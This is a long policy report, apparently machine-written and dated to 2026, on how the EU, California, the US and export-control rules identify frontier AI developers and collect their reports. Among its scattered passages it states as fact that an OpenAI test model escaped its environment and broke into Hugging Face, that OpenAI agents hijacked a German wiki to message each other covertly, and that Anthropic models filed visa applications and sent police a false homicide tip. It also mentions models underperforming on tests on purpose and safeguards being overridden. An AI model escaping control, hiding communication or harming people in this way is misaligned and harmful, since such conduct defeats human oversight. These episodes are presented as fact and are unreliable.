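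Outsiders could compare a public list with Epoch AI's list of models that probably exceed 10²⁵ operations. If a model appeared only on Epoch's list, they would have good reason to ask why. The discrepancy would not prove a breach, because Epoch's estimate might be wrong, the provider might not offer the model in Europe, or the Commission might have accepted a rebuttal.

#### A year without enforcement powers

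The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones had been hesitant to share information, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex. The official's example was the mandatory summary of training data, so the remark doesn't show that any large provider failed to notify the Commission of a model.

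The Commission also depended on goodwill for access to models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine its Claude Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson said at the time that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect.

### The AI Office's first formal requests

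Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The Office still prefers informal dialogue and intends to use these powers when this is not enough.

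The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The Office must therefore have already had some list of those providers, from notifications or its own research.

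Accounts differ on which companies received which questions. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* is more detailed and describes two sets of requests. According to Mondaq, the safety questions went to an unstated number of providers, including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

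If Mondaq is right, those companies are the clearest evidence so far of missing documents under any of these regimes. The Office could find them because companies have to publish the summaries. Notifications go to the Commission by email, so outsiders can't tell when one is missing. Some of the 30 may also have owed a notification, but the Commission has not said so, and many of their models were probably trained with well under 10²⁵ operations.

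#### Finding a model that nobody notified

The Office has to rely mostly on insiders and its own research to find such a model. Its new whistleblower tool lets employees and contractors report anonymously. Companies that build products on somebody else's model have a separate complaints channel, but they rarely know how much compute went into that model. According to Help Net Security, the general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers.

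The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. About 32 new models are forecast for 2026, so the unit could probably read every notification with some care. Searching for unreported models is a much larger job, and the same staff also have to follow up on incidents and safety plans.

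There is also a dispute about models that stay inside the company. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The commentary responds to an incident in summer 2026, when a model that OpenAI was still testing internally escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

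The Commission holds that a provider must notify when it knows it is *developing* one of the most advanced models. The two readings are compatible for a model the company means to sell, since the duty can then begin long before release. They conflict if the company never intends to sell the model, because a developer could argue that a model reserved for its own researchers needs no notification, however much compute its training used. That would be a serious gap for national security, since an internal model can also be stolen or misused.

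#### A report of unknown date

OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026 and used it to pass messages to each other. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, the public can't tell whether OpenAI complied. A report in May may have been soon enough, but one in September would have been hard to defend. Notifications that a model has crossed the threshold are separate from incident reports, but a late one would be just as hard to spot if the Commission also withheld its date.

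### California's first year

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

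National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main documents:

| Document | Who prepares it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Company website |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | Company website |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
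| Summary of risks from internal use of models | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on the developer's own schedule |

None of these documents has to state how much compute a training run used. An incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "internal use". A large developer can replace the three-month interval for risk summaries with any reasonable schedule it gives the state in writing. The public doesn't see that schedule, so it can't tell whether a summary is late.

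#### Nobody confirms who is covered

SB 53 doesn't have the state check whether a company has correctly judged that it passed the threshold. A developer starts publishing and filing once it believes it has passed 10²⁶ operations, and one that believes it hasn't does nothing and doesn't have to explain its calculation to anyone. The state might hear of a mistake from an employee, since the law protects whistleblowers. Members of the public can also report safety incidents, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, but they would need to know about an incident first.

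The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must report incidents but faces no such fine if it doesn't. This gap matters little for the best-known laboratories, which are obviously covered and have published safety policies for years. The doubtful cases are companies close to the threshold and well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

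#### The Carnegie report

The fullest assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The aim is to give lawmakers better evidence about AI risks before they decide on stricter rules.

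Verification is much less developed. The report lists choices California faces as it implements the law, including which companies such policies should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. It also concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These are basic questions for a law that has been in force for ten months, and the one about coverage shows that the work of identifying the right companies is unfinished.

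Several people who worked on the report have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law. One writer moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group moved to OpenAI. They know the subject well, but some readers may want someone more independent to judge whether the companies can be trusted.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury, catastrophic harm, access to a model's weights and deception of the developer. A model that broke into another company's computers and copied files without hurting anybody might fall outside it. The state could then receive every required incident report and still not learn of an event that a security agency would want to know about.

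### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but there is almost no record yet of how their laws work in practice. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* says that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and that annual independent audits in Illinois begin in 2028. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says that all three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, wherever the company is based.

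Both newer laws partly fix California's problem with identification. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that they require large developers to keep their ownership and business details up to date with a state agency. Officials can then compare the registered names with outside estimates of who trains the largest models. Illinois's auditors could also ask to see the compute records. But a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold will neither register nor hire an auditor, so registration and audits work best on companies that have already come forward.

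South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires companies above it to submit the results of their safety work to the science ministry. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so there is little enforcement to compare with Europe's.

### Late, missing and disputed reports

| Regime | Late reports | Missing reports | Disputed reports |
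|---|---|---|---|
| US survey, 2024 | Nothing public | Nothing public | Legal authority disputed, but no court ruling |
| EU AI Act | Date of OpenAI's incident report withheld | Over 30 companies without a training-data summary; no figures on notifications | Formal rebuttal procedure, but no known case |
| SB 53 | No official figures before 2027 | No register of covered developers | No procedure for disputing coverage |

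The lack of known violations is weak evidence that companies comply, because confidentiality would hide most violations. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. The Commission has not named the companies that received its requests. California exempts incident reports and risk summaries from its public-records law. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries of incidents. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from the safety frameworks they publish.

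Much of this secrecy is justified. Competitors could learn what a company will release next year from its training plan, and a description of how it guards its weights would help a thief. Those reasons don't apply to totals, such as how many notifications arrived, how many were late and how many rebuttals failed. Commerce's estimate of zero to 15 companies shows that an agency can publish at least a range.

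Even totals can reveal which company they refer to when very few are covered. If three developers exceed 10²⁶ operations and a state announces one late report, journalists will soon work out whose it was. The EU can publish totals with less risk of identifying a company, since its lower threshold covers more of them.

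## The classified US threshold for frontier models

Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the US threshold for frontier models is classified, which makes it hard for a company to know when to report. The thresholds in Europe and California are public, although the reports are confidential.

### How a model gets the label

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model performed.

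Read literally, the White House text has the director decide where the threshold lies but doesn't specify who applies it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes that the director does both. That is probably right, since the order names nobody else to apply the threshold.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Developers can use it to ask whether a model qualifies, to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and to help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a company plans to release a model to partners on 18 August and to the public on 1 September, the government's access could start on 19 July. An earlier draft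 allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

Under another clause, this part of the order can't be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The clause doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, such as export control laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to challenge a label.

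Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label. This is true of a model already on sale, because the NSA can get access to it like any other customer. Before release, the agency normally has nothing to test unless the developer provides the model. So although the label does not legally require the developer's consent, applying it to unreleased models, the order's main focus, depends in practice on the developer's cooperation.

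### Deciding when to come forward

A company that plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations can tell that the run is above California's threshold. But a start-up whose model can break into 30 of 100 test programs would not know whether the model is above the classified threshold, which might correspond to 20 programs or to 60. The start-up could ask the government, but that would take staff time and might delay its product. If it says nothing, it breaks no rule, and the government may not know that the model exists.

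The largest developers have an easier decision, since they can assume that every new flagship model qualifies. They can also learn from the government's past answers. If a company has submitted four models and the government labelled only the two strongest, the company knows roughly where the threshold lies. Newcomers, who most need guidance, have no such history and so know the least about the threshold.

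According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines covered models as closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Whether a model is state-of-the-art depends on what rivals' models can do, including unreleased ones. "National-security risk" may be broader than the order's test, which measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking might therefore fit the framework's definition and still fall below the classified threshold.

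In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said more bluntly that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model. That may be enough for Google, but a firm of fifty people that fine-tunes models for security work could reasonably assume it isn't covered.

#### Models outside the framework

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that even companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. The government can test an open model after its release without anyone's help, but that is too late for the early warning the framework is meant to provide, because nobody can recall the weights. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies on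 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open models. This might bring in US developers, but a Chinese company would have little reason to volunteer.

Another gap concerns models that companies keep internal. The order refers to models "under development", but officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. If a developer never plans to release a model, the 30-day period has no date to run from. This gap matters in practice because an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

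Submitting a model may also disrupt the developer's own research. Axios reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the review, and Nolan interpreted "employees" as the developer's staff. If that is right, a company that uses its newest model for research would lose some of that use for up to a month, which would give it a reason to submit late or not at all.

### The record from June to December 2026

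The government's first major action after the order did not use the voluntary framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. The department cited reports that people could override Fable's safeguards and use it to create cyber threats (Mondaq, 2026). It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no way to tell them apart from US citizens, so it disabled the models worldwide. On 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

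Anthropic had shown the government Fable before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Other developers could conclude that sharing a model before release doesn't protect them. They could also conclude that withholding it is more dangerous, since the government had shown it could shut a model down in an afternoon. The reports about Fable's safeguards came after its release, so the episode doesn't show that the preview caused the shutdown.

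The government was less forceful with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. It argues that the export controls were an implicit threat, which made OpenAI's agreement voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made a similar argument on the day of the limited release.

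The two cases support that argument fairly well for the leading laboratories. OpenAI delayed a product it had been ready to launch, just after seeing a competitor lose access to its own. Neither case shows how the government would treat a small developer. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it mainly objects to a president deciding such cases alone and in secret.

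#### The unpublished framework

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on a draft of the framework before the 1 August deadline. On 4 August the White House presented the final version to a group of companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely on memory. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

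In late September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord applies to the companies that signed it, so they don't have to work out whether they are covered, but it doesn't help the government find other companies developing frontier models.

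#### The October statement on incidents

On 9 October the administration went further, at least in its language. Anthropic had told officials about incidents it discovered in late September. In one, a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. In another, a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had set up five days earlier, responded that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that they called this process "not optional".

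The 9 October statement cites no law, doesn't define an incident and sets no penalty for not reporting. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Two days later its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, cited the visa case as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If officials were still considering a mandatory rule, the statement's demand was probably backed by political pressure rather than a legal duty.

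Incident reports don't depend on the secret threshold, because a company can tell that its model has broken into a website without knowing how the NSA would score the model. But a company can report an incident only after the harm has happened, and only if it notices. For example, Anthropic found the visa application from May about four months later.

#### Developments in December

The task force is due to make its recommendations in February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is responsible for building a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

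On 3 December the six signatories of the accord agreed that each company would form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors' findings. An auditor with access to a company's test results could notice a powerful model that nobody had shown to the government, but the published commitments do not make clear whether the auditor would have to tell anyone.

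A day earlier, the NSA and two other agencies had confirmed that US companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies didn't identify the affected systems. These disclosures are the best public evidence that developers will report something important to national security without a published threshold. But the discoveries were obviously serious, and the large laboratories were already in regular contact with officials.

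Half a year of a single, partly secret programme shows that leading developers will hand over models and delay releases when the government asks, but it supports few other conclusions. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is in the right place or how often the NSA labels a model wrongly, because the test results are secret and the order doesn't require a public list of covered models. They also can't separate the effects of secrecy from those of the June directive. OpenAI might have cooperated just as readily with a published threshold, or less readily if Commerce had left Anthropic alone.

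### What needs to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. If the NSA published its exercises, developers could train models on them, and a high score would no longer mean much. Publishing exercises that used real, unrepaired flaws would also reveal those flaws to attackers. The cryptography statement similarly withheld the names of the weak systems, which would have helped anyone trying to break them.

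The government also has reasons to keep the threshold secret. Foreign intelligence services might learn from a published threshold what level of attack the United States finds hard to withstand. A developer could also aim just below it, for instance by making the model perform badly on the relevant tasks during the test. These risks depend on how much detail the government publishes. A developer could easily aim below an exact pass mark on a known test, while a general description, such as "can break into a defended company network without human help", would reveal very little.

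Secrecy is hardest to justify for the procedure. A foreign spy gains almost nothing from knowing which office a developer should contact, how long a review lasts or how to appeal. Some details, such as where the government stores the models, could help a thief, but officials could leave those out of a public version.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that governments may review powerful models and keep some technical details classified, but argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. Under De Mooy's proposal, a developer that disagrees with the result would get written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different authority. Reviews would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power.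 The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided.

The figures would be easy to provide and would answer some of the questions the record leaves open. A real appeal is harder to arrange, because a company can't contest a test it isn't allowed to see. The NSA currently sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

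Such assessors would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would designate them under the proposal and the NSA is part of that department. They could still find a badly designed test or a scoring mistake. They could not help a developer that doesn't know it should come forward, because they can only check models that have already reached the government.

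### A public screen with classified tests

To address that problem, De Mooy proposes pairing the classified tests with a public screen based on either compute or capability. A developer above the screen would know the government might review its model. The tests would then determine whether the model was dangerous enough to count as covered.

| | Model would pass the classified threshold | Model would not pass it |
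|---|---|---|
| Above the public screen | Developer comes forward; the government labels the model | Developer comes forward; the government clears the model |
| Below the public screen | No report, unless the developer volunteers | No report, and no need for one |

An agency the size of the NSA could probably handle the 17 or so new models forecast to exceed 10²⁶ operations in 2026. Most of the difficulty comes from models in the lower left cell of the table. To help catch these models, De Mooy's proposal also includes checks for important changes after the main training run, incident reports and a power to update the criteria.

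A public capability screen would fit the security concern better. The government could publish a set of hacking exercises, different from the classified ones, and ask developers to come forward if their model solves more than a certain share. But a model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use and how much money the tester spends. The rule would have to specify these conditions, and officials would have to replace the exercises once models could solve them. It would make sense to use both screens and ask developers to come forward if their model exceeds either one.

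#### How well export control fits as a precedent

De Mooy cites export control as a precedent, since it has combined public thresholds with secret assessments for decades. The government published limits on encryption key length and computer hardware performance so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified.

The export-control precedent shows that a government can publish a usable number without revealing everything behind it. The precedent fits a capability threshold less well. A chip maker can calculate a chip's performance from its design before making it, but an AI developer has to train and test a model to learn how well it hacks, and two careful testers may get different answers. A compute screen is much closer to the precedent, although it is a poorer guide to danger than a capability test.

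Export controls aren't wholly public either. Mondaq describes "is informed" letters, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular product. Nvidia received such letters about sales to China in 2025. A recipient's competitors may not know that it needs a licence. The June directive against Anthropic also relied on export-control powers, and there was no published capability threshold that the company could have checked beforehand.

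Officials could use a similar letter for some models below a public screen. If they learned that a small developer had an unusually capable model, they could notify that developer individually and ask to test it. This would be fairer than expecting the developer to guess a classified threshold, provided that the developer had more than 90 minutes to respond and could appeal. But officials would still have to hear about the model, perhaps from an employee, a customer or the company that rented out the chips.

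The government would also need a legal basis to enforce the screen. De Mooy notes that an executive order can't create new penalties or licensing duties unless it draws on powers Congress has already granted. If a public screen were added to the present framework, developers would know when the government wanted to hear from them, but they could still decline to respond. To require a response, the government would have to use an existing law, such as the Defense Production Act, or get a new one from Congress.

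## Reports by chip sellers, cloud companies and investors

A developer that never reports a training run has usually still bought chips, rented them or raised money. Some US rules and proposals therefore put the duty to report on chip sellers, cloud companies and investors, which have to find out who the developer is and sometimes what it is training. The most far-reaching of these rules took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

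### The rule on rented computing power

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a US licence to receive the most advanced AI chips, even through an office in another country. But renting the chips appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms.

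The new rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence for some shipments of advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to data centres anywhere outside the United States. The shipper needs a licence if it knows that the chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or about 20 other places, most of them under a US arms embargo. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides on applications case by case.

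#### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100, that is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips, so a customer passes the threshold with its 758th H100. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or four racks of the B300, are enough.

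At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) perform:

758 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

They would need about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations, and a little over a year to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵. To finish a 10²⁶ run in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, 43 times as many as the rule allows without a licence.

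Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that the Bureau wants to hinder training in the listed countries. A threshold this low can still affect that training. At the same utilisation, 758 H100s could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V2's, about 10²⁴ operations, in less than six weeks.

#### Capacity and training runs

A purchase threshold and a training-run threshold pick out different activities, as these invented cases show:

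| Activity | Licence needed for the chips under section 744.24? | Training run above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company serves a chatbot from 1,000 rented H100s in Norway | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on rented chips in Norway | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese company trains the same model on rented chips in Texas | No | Yes |
| A US company trains the same model on its own chips in Norway | No | Yes |

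The rule depends on how much capacity a customer has and where its parent is based, while a run threshold applies to any developer that uses enough operations for training. The rule's criteria suit an export control, which is meant to keep capacity away from particular countries. But the Bureau's licence files can't serve as a list of large training runs, because they would include many customers running chatbots and leave out nearly every American laboratory.

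The one exemption based on use covers data centres that provide computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers, if the supplier files a report with the Bureau. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the report must identify the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier made. Katten also notes that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exemption, since it gives operators serving such systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

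#### Whose capacity counts

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning ones that share resources and workloads as one system. A digital link is enough, so an operator can't avoid the rule by putting 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings.

It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers from the listed countries combined. The rule's wording, as National Law Review quotes it, refers to computing power provided to "companies", which suggests a combined total. Katten describes the threshold as an amount provided to one company and advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre, they have 6.3 million TPP each and 12.7 million together, so the supplier needs a licence only if the threshold applies to the combined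 total.

Nobody adds up what a single customer rents from different operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and have 7,000 chips without putting any data centre over the threshold. The company would struggle to use them for one large training run, which needs fast connections between the chips, but they would work well for running a finished model.

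The Bureau has a second test for small data centres. The 2023 control covers chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a listed country. The new preamble interprets this phrase to include any data centre where such a company is the primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. For data centres in countries with no licence requirement of their own, the two tests work like this:

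| H100s in the data centre | H100s one Chinese company uses | Above 12 million TPP? | Above half of the total? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | Yes | No (8%) | Yes |
| 300 | 200 | No (3.2 million) | Yes (67%) | Yes, on the Bureau's reading |
| 2,000 | 500 | No (7.9 million) | No (25%) | No |

The Bureau maintains that the 2023 control has always had this meaning, which would make many past rental deals illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past deals contestable. The Bureau wants companies that broke the control to disclose it voluntarily, but an operator that took legal advice in 2025 and rented to a Chinese customer would be admitting to a violation it may not have committed. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before disclosing. The number of disclosures will therefore be a poor measure of how many such deals there were.

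### What a seller has to find out

As in Commerce's 2024 draft, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's general guidance, exporters have traditionally had no duty to "go behind" a customer's word unless there are warning signs or an express requirement. The new rule reverses this for data centres. To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller is expected to have obtained information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether Chinese or other listed owners control any of its customers.

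Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 H100s to an operator in Norway. The seller asks for the operator's customer checks and learns that a Singapore company will rent 900 of the chips. If that company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the seller needs a licence. If the operator instead refuses to answer because its contracts are confidential, the refusal is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of the prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or cancel the sale.

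If the operator says it has no Chinese customers but takes one on a year later, the responsibility moves to the operator. The rule treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, which needs its own authorisation. A seller that ships without a licence has to warn the buyer about this requirement in writing. Operators that already had Chinese customers when the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

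The presumption is the best part of the design because it gives everyone in the chain a reason to answer questions, but it does nothing about false answers. If an operator invents a respectable customer, the seller's records will look complete, and the seller may then lack knowledge in the legal sense. The rule also gives the Bureau little regular information. A seller that decides it doesn't need a licence keeps its records and, outside the special cases, reports nothing. An inspector can check those records later only after choosing that seller, though this is still more than the FRONTIER Act would provide for developers below its threshold.

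#### Owners and indirect customers

The licence test refers to a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, but the customer checks must cover "direct or indirect ownership or control". A Chinese fund that owns 30% of a Singapore company may not be its parent but might control its board. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule as requiring sellers to consider control as well as ownership. That would catch more front companies, but server makers would have to judge who controls a customer, which shareholder lists often don't show.

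According to Holland & Knight, the preamble also covers a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a company inside them, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. A Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s and licenses its model to a bank in Beijing seems to fit that description. To discover this, the operator would need to know who its customer's customers are, and the server maker would depend on the operator to tell it.

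Ownership checks work badly against companies that prepare for them. Chinese AI companies are already looking for ways to use data centres in the United States and Europe through local entities with no obvious ties to China, according to industry insiders in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The insiders consider these arrangements risky and doubt they would provide enough computing power to train new models.

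### Monthly reports from five countries

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. This requirement has no 12-million-TPP minimum. Shipments to recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports them monthly.

National Law Review (2026) lists what a report has to contain:

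- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
- its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

Exporters have to report by the first business day of the month after they ship. An exporter that ships on 30 December 2026 has to report by 4 January 2027.

These reports contain the kind of figure that Commerce's 2024 draft left out of a developer's first notification. Officials can multiply each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the quantity shipped. A shipment of 100 eight-chip H100 servers, for example, has a combined TPP of 12.7 million. But the reports don't cover what the chips are for, who rents them afterwards or whether they are still there six months later.

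The exemption is also based on the assumption that an American headquarters lowers the risk. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia (reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026). The 2023 control still applies if the owner is a company headquartered in China, and the monthly report should name that parent. But there may be no foreign parent to name if the owners are private individuals.

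### Customer checks by cloud companies

The November rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because they haven't been exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Covering those chips would require a duty on renting out computing power, whether or not the chips are exported.

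Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a duty in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They took the model from banking, where banks must establish who a client is before opening an account. Under their scheme, the government and industry would agree on a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt ordinary customers. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers above it, keep records and report risky customers to the government. Egan and Heim thought the scheme had an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can limit a customer's use and cut off access at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip.

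Commerce proposed a version in January 2024, separate from its September proposal on reports by developers. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and make sure foreign resellers did the same. If a company knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model usable for malicious cyber activity, it would have had to report this within 15 days. The report would have included the estimated number of operations and the dates of the run, neither of which developers have to report under most of the regimes described so far.

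Commerce had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. The identity checks were based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, but the reports on AI training lost their legal basis when he revoked Executive Order 14110.

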